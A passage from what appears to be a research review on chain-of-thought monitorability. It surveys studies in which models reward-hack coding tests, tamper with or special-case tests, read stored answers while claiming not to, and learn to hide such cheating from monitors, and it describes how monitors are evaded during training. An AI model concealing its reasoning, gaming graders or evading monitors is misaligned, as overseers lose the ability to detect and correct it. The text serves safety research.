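These measurements could still miss a rare but important effect. Suppose a model mentions a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. The grader would then penalise 15 in every million attempts, too few to change the average scores. But the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals, and developers would lose evidence that it had them. The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at roughly 3%.

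The pressure was far weaker than in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the monitor read every trace. But training runs at leading companies are so large that even a tiny affected share could involve more training than most published experiments. Comparisons should therefore use total pressure, which outsiders can't calculate because companies keep the size of their training runs secret.

### A wrong task reward without pressure on the trace

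Even if no grader sees the trace, monitoring can fail when the task reward favours the wrong behavior. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks with rewards that conflicted with the instructions:

- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, and the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- In the judging task, the model scored two responses that people had rated equally good, and the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
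- In the coding task, the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but not all of them.

They also trained a control version of each model with the correct reward. A monitor read the task and the trace, but not the answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal. The table shows results averaged across the three models.

| Task | Violations with correct reward | Violations with wrong reward | Monitorability (g-mean²) |
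|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the violations. In the length task, a model could write three times the permitted number of words after a trace that was mostly about staying within the limit. Monitorability stayed low while violations became common, rather than falling from a high starting point as the paper's title suggests.

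The result didn't depend on an open contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, average monitorability in the length task was about the same (0.19, compared with 0.21 with the limit).

Baker and colleagues' first model also earned rewards for cheating, yet it described the cheating openly in its traces. Much of the difference may come from how much planning each kind of cheating requires. An agent that tampers with tests has to find the right files and decide what to change, while writing too much or preferring Gemini can become a habit that needs no plan.

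Two other findings support this explanation. In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, the monitor did well when the trace contained a draft of the program, and badly when the trace had shrunk to a few words. Guan and colleagues found clear monitoring failures in tasks where the model's tools were broken and the model only had to claim that it had finished.

A trace can also influence an answer without showing a reader any sign of a problem. Yan and Hewitt gave traces from the length task to a model that had not been trained on that task. Some traces stated the goal of exceeding the limit, while others only listed many topics to cover. The model exceeded the limit about equally often with both kinds. Changing the trace and measuring the effect on the answer could therefore show a strong effect even when a monitor would see nothing wrong.

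Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to train the model to write down what the reward favours. A language model infers a description of this by comparing answers that earned different rewards, so no one has to know in advance what is wrong. The trainer adds the description to the prompt for half of the attempts, then updates the model as if the description had not been there, which teaches the model to state the goal itself.

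With this method, the monitor flagged 85% of violations, and average monitorability rose from 0.13 to 0.37. False alarms also increased, including for some correctly trained models. The average violation rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly made violations easier to see.

### Ordinary training at a larger scale

A reward that mostly matches the task may do less harm. Guan and colleagues measured monitorability during two large OpenAI training runs, for o3 and an early version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max. OpenAI put no direct pressure on the content of the reasoning traces in either run. Monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also reports early gains from training on tasks with checkable answers, but finds that the gains depend strongly on the training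 data.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its traces contain. In OpenAI's earlier tests, this control declined with more post-training, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. These measures are indirect, but OpenAI concludes from them that monitoring will become harder as models improve.

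Released models already show signs of this. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, performs better than earlier models but is harder to monitor. AISI's pre-release tests of new models also indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### How strongly a monitor should intervene

Some developers may still want to use monitors during training, because leaving cheating unpunished also has drawbacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared ways of doing this. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B without reasoning traces, so the monitors read its answers or internal activity. Applying the results to reasoning traces is therefore an inference.

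In the main experiment, the model could pass a coding task by replacing the function that ran the tests. The researchers ran each set-up ten times. With a simple penalty from either a language model or a probe, most runs still ended in cheating.

They then simulated monitors whose mistakes were random. One with 90% accuracy prevented cheating better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The rewards show why cheating stops paying. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and a flag cost 3. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time,

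average reward for cheating = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

average reward for honest attempts = 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

By the same calculation, cheating again earns the higher reward if the monitor catches less than 75% of it. A real monitor's detection rate can fall that low because its mistakes follow patterns, and training reinforces answers that fit them. In three of the runs, the language-model monitor's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other language models that had played no part in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers, so switching to a fresh monitor afterwards would not have solved the problem.

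Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more, but they also put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. When the monitor was a probe and its share of the reward grew, the model's internal activity shifted further from what the probe could recognize. At the strongest setting, 40% of runs broke down and produced only incorrect answers.

Discarding the attempts that a probe flagged, instead of penalizing them, prevented this shift. A discarded attempt, unlike a penalized one, provides no training signal, so the model isn't trained to avoid whatever triggered the flag. The model could still learn any form of cheating that the probe had missed from the start.

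Easier problems also made cheating less likely to take over, because an honest attempt is worth more when the model is likely to succeed. Without any monitor, cheating took over in all the runs on hard problems but in only 60% of those on easy ones.

The researchers applied these lessons to medical questions, where the model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken guesses. Using a stronger language-model monitor with a lower threshold for flagging, along with easier questions, reduced this behavior by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Training against a monitor can therefore work, but the monitor's accuracy before training doesn't show how well it will work during training.

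### Penalties for admissions and rewards for accuracy

Rewarding a trace can also make monitoring easier. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward mutual information between the trace and the output, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. For example, if a model cheats half the time, its traces provide one bit of information about cheating if they always reveal when it cheats, and none if they look the same either way. Training with this reward restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose traces had become less informative, and also improved monitorability in models whose traces had not deteriorated.

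Anwar and colleagues' reward and Baker and colleagues' penalty push the reasoning trace in opposite directions. A prediction reward does not directly push it in either direction. Suppose the coding agent tampers with the tests so that all 40 pass, when an honest repair would have passed 35. The table compares three traces the agent could have written before tampering.

| Trace | Reward with a penalty for admissions | Prediction reward |
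|---|---|---|
| Mentions the tampering, predicts 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't mention it, predicts 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't mention it, predicts 35 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty gives the agent a reason to leave the tampering out of its reasoning. The prediction reward scores the first two traces the same, so it gives the agent no reason to hide or mention the tampering. It does penalize the third trace, in which the agent predicts the result of honest work and then cheats.

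This comparison assumes that the matcher sees only the prediction and the outcome. If the matcher is a language model that reads the whole trace, it might score the first trace lower because of the admission, and the prediction reward would then partly penalise openness.

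## When grading predictions would keep reasoning open and when it would not

Penalizing models for admitting misbehavior in their reasoning has taught them to hide it, while some other rewards on reasoning text have done no measurable harm. In 2026, researchers proposed a framework for predicting which rewards will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

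The framework splits the reward into an output reward and a trace reward. The output reward depends only on the final output, for example on whether the code passes its tests. The trace reward depends only on the words of the reasoning trace, for example on whether a monitor finds an admission of cheating. The output reward puts pressure on the model's computation, because only some computations lead to a good output, while the trace reward puts pressure only on the words.

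The researchers assume that a model starts out transparent, because current models tend to write down the critical steps when a problem is hard. They then ask whether a trace can earn the trace reward and still describe the computation that earns the output reward.

- The two rewards are in conflict if no trace can do both. A model that passes the tests by cheating, and loses reward for mentioning it, can't describe what it is doing and keep the full reward.
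- They are orthogonal if some trace can do both. A model that has to reason in capital letters can still announce its plan to cheat, in capital letters.
- They are aligned if earning the trace reward makes the model do computation that also improves its output. Rewarding sound steps in a derivation can work this way.

The researchers tested the framework on two tasks. In one, the model tracked a series of coin flips to work out the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. In the other, the model put a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other two kinds of reward. In the coin task, one conflicting reward penalized length, which led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with confidence.

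The conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn. This may be why some earlier experiments that put pressure on traces produced no concealment.

To classify a reward, the trainer has to know which computation earns the output reward. A trainer who doesn't realize that the tests can be fooled may think a penalty for talk of cheating is harmless. The two test tasks avoid this problem because the researchers knew what the model had to work out.

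### The coding agent in each category

Applying the framework to prediction rewards is an inference, and it fits them imperfectly. A prediction reward depends on both a sentence in the trace and what the environment shows after the action, so it belongs to neither part of the split. But if we hold the action fixed, it behaves like a trace reward that is highest when the prediction is true.

Suppose the coding agent has two candidate patches, one that would pass 38 tests and one that would pass 31. It forecasts both results and submits the patch with the better forecast. If its forecasts pick the right patch 60% of the time, it passes 35.2 tests on average. If training raises that to 80%, it passes 36.6. The work that improves the forecast also improves the output, so the rewards for the two are aligned, but the agent may not write that work down. Mule and colleagues' model stopped reasoning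 while it was still learning to forecast, so alignment helps a reader only if the agent needs written reasoning to forecast well.

Suppose the agent has already settled on a patch and adds "I expect 38 of 40 tests to pass" because the format requires it. The prediction is useless, but it doesn't hide any reasoning, so the rewards are orthogonal. A length limit on the trace could change this. If the limit is 200 words and a detailed forecast takes 80, the agent has 120 left for its reasoning and may start to abbreviate, as the model in the coin task did.

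Finally, suppose the agent special-cases the tests by writing code that recognizes the 40 test inputs and returns stored answers. It correctly predicts 40 passes. If another part of the reward penalizes traces that mention special-casing, that penalty conflicts with the task reward, and the agent will tend to leave the special-casing out of its reasoning. As with the tampering in the previous section, the prediction reward doesn't change this, because an agent with an honest patch could make the same prediction.

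The forecast would be more revealing if the agent also had to predict the results of hidden tests. A forecast that "40 visible tests will pass, and 12 of the 40 hidden ones" would expose the trick. But a small reward for accuracy can't make up for a large penalty for admitting the trick if the monitor is likely to notice the admission. If an accurate hidden forecast adds 0.1 to the reward and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1, the agent gains by being honest only when the monitor would flag it less than one time in ten.

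### The nearest measurements

No study appears to have compared monitorability before and after training on graded predictions. The closest work rewards a model for stating in its trace what influences its answer and then giving that answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models prompts with an added influence, such as a suggested answer, a new medical finding or pressure to deceive. One language model then judged separately whether the answer matched the result the influence favoured and whether the trace cited the influence and committed to the same result.

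| Answer follows the influence | Trace says it will, and why | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

As with a prediction reward, the trace scores highest when it matches what comes next, but here that is the model's own answer rather than a result from the environment.

Fu and colleagues measured monitorability on a scale from 0 to 100, using three monitors not used in training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, the score rose from 46 to 76 for Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, but only from 73.5 to 74.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. They also tried two methods that train on guidance from a copy of the original model instead of a reward. The average score rose in all 27 combinations of the three methods, three models and three monitors. They did not test models instructed to conceal their reasoning.

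This reward can make a trace more open without making the model behave better. A deceptive answer earns 4 if the model explains it in the trace, while an honest answer with no mention of the deception earns 0. In one example, the model had to market an app that secretly collected user data. The original model rejected deception in its trace, but promoted the app's privacy in its answer anyway. After training, the model explained in its traces that it would promote privacy because of the pressure for downloads. These later traces would be much more useful to a monitor, but the answer was just as misleading.

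Fu and colleagues also found a problem with how studies measure such changes. In the example from the previous section, a model answers D in 85 of 100 runs with a hint, and the hint caused at least 60 of those answers. The monitor flags 51 of the 85. If all 51 flags fall on those 60 answers, the monitor catches 85% of them. If 25 flags fall on the answers that would have been D anyway, only 26 are left, and the monitor catches 43%. The standard adjusted score reports the higher figure. In general, if r is the share of D answers flagged and R is the smallest share that the hint could have caused,

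(r + R − 1) / R ≤ true detection rate ≤ r / R

with the lower limit never below 0 and the upper never above 1. The choice can reverse a conclusion. On one set of logic questions, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12 points and lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.

A study of prediction rewards should therefore report both limits. It should also include a control model trained the same way but without the prediction reward, because ordinary training on checkable answers can raise monitorability too. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that diverse data and instruction-following examples are critical for that effect.

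### When no one rewards the trace

A developer can't guarantee open reasoning by avoiding a conflicting trace reward. Yan and Hewitt put no reward on the trace, and their monitor still missed most violations when the task reward was wrong. The result can also depend on chance. In the coding task, one model's monitorability averaged 0.27 across three runs, and the standard deviation was also 0.27, because its traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code" in only some of the runs. Using a stronger monitor raised the average score across all tasks by only 0.09.

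The framework assumes that the important computation happens in the written trace, and these models may not have needed the trace to get their reward. A graded forecast might help in such cases, although no one has tried it. In the coding task, which rewarded programs for passing only some of their ten tests, an agent that also had to forecast its result would get the most reward by writing something like "7 of 10 tests will pass", which would show that it didn't expect to do what the user asked. In the length task, an accurate forecast of the word count would show that the answer would exceed the limit.

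Grading predictions can fail to keep reasoning open in the judging task. A model could accurately predict that it would give the first response a score of 0.9 without revealing that it preferred this response because it came from Gemini.

### Forecasting what the grader will accept

When the tests have gaps, a model that predicts the test result is predicting what the grader will accept. Models seem to develop this skill well before they start to cheat regularly.

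Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with incomplete tests. An incorrect program could pass these tests in three ways, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The researchers used a complete set of tests to check which solutions were correct, but those results did not count toward the model's reward.

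Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how a wrong solution might get past the grader. Two other language models scored the replies. Beigi and colleagues call the three abilities these questions test PRIME, after the title of their paper.

| What the model does | Training step at which it passes the threshold |
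|---|---|
| Judges whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicts what the grader accepts | 47 |
| Explains how to exploit the grader | 103 |
| Cheats in at least a quarter of attempts | 164 |

The PRIME score is the share of known cheats for which the model shows all three abilities. It predicted later cheating better than current behavior did. Some versions of the model cheated in fewer than 5% of attempts but had high PRIME scores, and 20 steps later they cheated in 37%. Versions that already cheated in 15% to 30% of attempts but had low scores reached only 25%.

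The ability also survived training on complete tests. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to these tests, and its cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but its PRIME score hardly moved. When they brought back the faulty tests 60 steps later, the model took 22 steps to reach the point of cheating in a quarter of its attempts, compared with 164 the first time.

Rewarding forecasts of test results might strengthen this. Beigi and colleagues did not test it, but such a reward directly trains the second ability in the table. If the coding agent returns an object that compares equal to anything and forecasts 40 passes, it earns the full prediction reward for understanding the flaw in the tests. It would also get this feedback on every attempt, so it might learn where the flaws are sooner than from the task reward alone.

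However, the order of the steps does not prove that predicting the grader leads to cheating, because a careful programmer also knows what the tests will accept. In 17% of the examples, the model recognized that the grader would accept a wrong solution but didn't identify a way to exploit this. When the researchers removed the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities, cheating fell by 26 percentage points, and accuracy on coding problems without a grader barely changed (61% to 59%). But the model also wrote fewer partly correct solutions that passed the faulty tests, so it seems to use the same abilities to satisfy a grader honestly and dishonestly.

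A trainer can reduce the risk by grading the forecast against complete tests that the agent can't game. That would train the agent to predict whether its code works. If the complete tests are too slow to run every time, the trainer could run them on a random tenth of attempts. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast would still have the best expected score, because sampling shrinks every expected score by the same factor. If the agent also forecast its result on the tests it can game, a developer could treat a much higher forecast for those tests as a warning that it expected to pass them without solving the problem.

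This warning would probably come late. At step 40, when Beigi and colleagues' model reasoned about known cheats, it treated them as correct solutions 82% of the time and acknowledged that they were wrong 11% of the time. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. A model that treats its cheat as a correct solution will predict that the hidden tests will pass too. The prediction reward would penalize that mistake, which might make the warning come earlier.

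### How pressure on outputs reaches the trace

One way to protect the trace is to ask the model to put its forecast in the output, where monitors don't rely on it. But rewarding the output can also change the trace, an effect known as spillover.

*Research note optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* shows this with Qwen3-4B on simple puzzles. In one, the model had to work out which objects activate a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in its final explanation. The penalty didn't apply to the reasoning trace, but in some runs the word disappeared from the trace completely.

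In a second experiment, which is closer to monitoring, the researchers made a puzzle impossible to solve honestly by changing the answer in the file that checked it. To succeed, the model had to read the stored answer or alter the file. A language model that saw neither the commands nor the trace judged the text written alongside the commands, and the model lost reward if that text mentioned reading the file. The model then mentioned reading the file less in its trace too. In most runs, it read the file and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't. Its success rate was also 11 percentage points lower than that of a model without the penalty, but it reached 87% in a run four times as long, where its traces almost never mentioned reading the file.

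Spillover has two likely causes. The same weights produce the trace and the output, so a habit learned in one can appear in the other. The model also reads its trace before writing its output, so if the trace avoids a topic, the output is more likely to avoid it too, and training then reinforces both. When the researchers used separate models for the trace and the output, "detector" sometimes stayed in the trace, but results varied widely between runs.

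Spillover from grading a forecast in the output would mostly favour traces that lead to accurate forecasts, which is not a problem for monitoring. The danger comes from other rewards on the same text. If users see the forecast and give lower ratings to agents that write "this patch will probably fail", the agent might learn to write hopeful forecasts, and then to leave its doubts out of the trace.

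### Three places for the forecast

The trainer can ask for the prediction inside the reasoning, in a separate field after it, or in a new prompt once the agent has acted. The table compares these options based on how each works.

| Place | Can the forecast guide the action? | How the reward reaches the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the reasoning | Yes | Directly |
| In a field after the reasoning, before the action | Yes, if the agent can still change its plan | Through spillover, and directly if every token shares the reward |
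| In a new prompt after the action | Not that action | Through spillover |

Putting the forecast in a field protects the trace only if the trainer gives credit for accuracy to the words of the forecast alone, as Ma and colleagues did for confidence. Basic GRPO would instead reinforce the whole trace when the forecast is accurate.

OpenAI has tested a related use of the third arrangement. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to follow its answer with a report, called a confession, that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. The trainer rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

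The researchers tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and it learned to fool the judge by adding "(12)" or "(18)" to sentences of other lengths. The judge became worse at catching these violations in the answers. The confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate until they were right nearly 100% of the time. Barak and colleagues think this is because an admission is easy to write and check. If denying a violation fools the judge half of the time, the model does better by admitting it if the judge accepts admissions more than half of the time.

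A forecast could work in the same way. After submitting its patch and before the tests run, the agent would predict, in reply to a new prompt, how many visible and hidden tests will pass. The test runner would grade the reply, so the score would not depend on a judge. Direct questions can also reveal knowledge missing from the trace. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the model's understanding of how to exploit the grader appeared only when they asked.

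However, separate reports can't replace the trace. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors the confession instead of the trace, the monitors often did worse, although many of the tests asked about the influence of a hint, which confessions are not designed to report. In a report, a model also answers only the questions the developer thinks to ask, while a trace may reveal a problem no one expected. But a report still works when the trace is unreadable or the model writes none.

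For monitoring, the new prompt looks like the safest place for a forecast. The main drawback is that the forecast can't improve the action it describes. This may matter little, since no experiment has yet shown that agents trained on prediction rewards use their predictions to choose what to do.

### Whether to keep all reward off the trace

Some safety researchers and developers would rather put no reward on reasoning text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers, all else equal, avoid training traces to "look nice". It argues that monitoring works only while a model's written thoughts match its actions. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training can remove visible problems while leaving harmful ones in place. A developer could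 then believe a model is safe when it has only learned to look safe.

A complete ban is also easy to check. Redwood Research suggests altering the trace in a sample of runs, while keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the reward changes. Grading a forecast inside the trace would fail this test by design, and making an exception for it would make accidental exposure harder to spot. Grading a forecast in a separate field or a new prompt would pass.

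The opposing view is that the effect depends on the reward. The framework and Fu and colleagues' experiment both support this view, since some rewards left traces as open as before or more open. Even the Frontier Model Forum allows for process supervision. A ban might also achieve little by itself. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading, Redwood Research argues that spillover, or training new models on text from earlier ones, could plausibly matter more than the small amount of direct pressure in that case. It thinks companies and activists would be mistaken to focus too much on direct training.

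The case for making an exception for prediction rewards is weak so far, because a trainer who wants better forecasts can train prediction separately from the reasoning trace, as RWML did. An exception would make sense if a controlled study found that grading forecasts inside the trace improved the agent's choices without making the trace harder to monitor.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI has committed not to put optimization pressure directly on the traces of its frontier reasoning models. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* also commits OpenAI to reporting regularly on how well models can control what their traces contain, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In its tests, 13 models were given instructions about their own reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. The frontier models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and slightly more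 often when told they were being monitored. These figures predate OpenAI's warning that monitoring will get harder.

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Redwood Research lists three occasions when Anthropic departed from this practice. In the first, traces from Claude Opus 4 were exposed to the reward, apparently because the company's priorities were unclear. In the second, a technical error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The third was the error, mentioned in the previous section, that occurred in 8% of episodes and affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

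Inspecting 100 random samples would almost certainly have caught the 8% error, but would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the smaller one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude models seem to put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do. He suspects spillover, because Claude sometimes does its thinking in the output and doesn't strongly distinguish between thinking and output.

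Some developers of open-weight models deliberately reward reasoning traces. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, and the model that scored R1's responses for harmlessness read the trace as well as the answer. MiniMax trained M1's traces heavily against a reward model, and M1 learned to exploit the reward model by writing at length. Developers also shape traces by choosing readable examples for the model to imitate. Between two rounds of reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek filtered out examples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

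Outsiders can't yet compare these practices well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural their models' traces are, how faithful the traces are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the traces improve that detection. In its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four. The paper also asks developers to give third parties access to traces. The Frontier Model Forum stops short of recommending that companies publish traces, because public attention could push developers to clean up the reasoning that monitors need to see.
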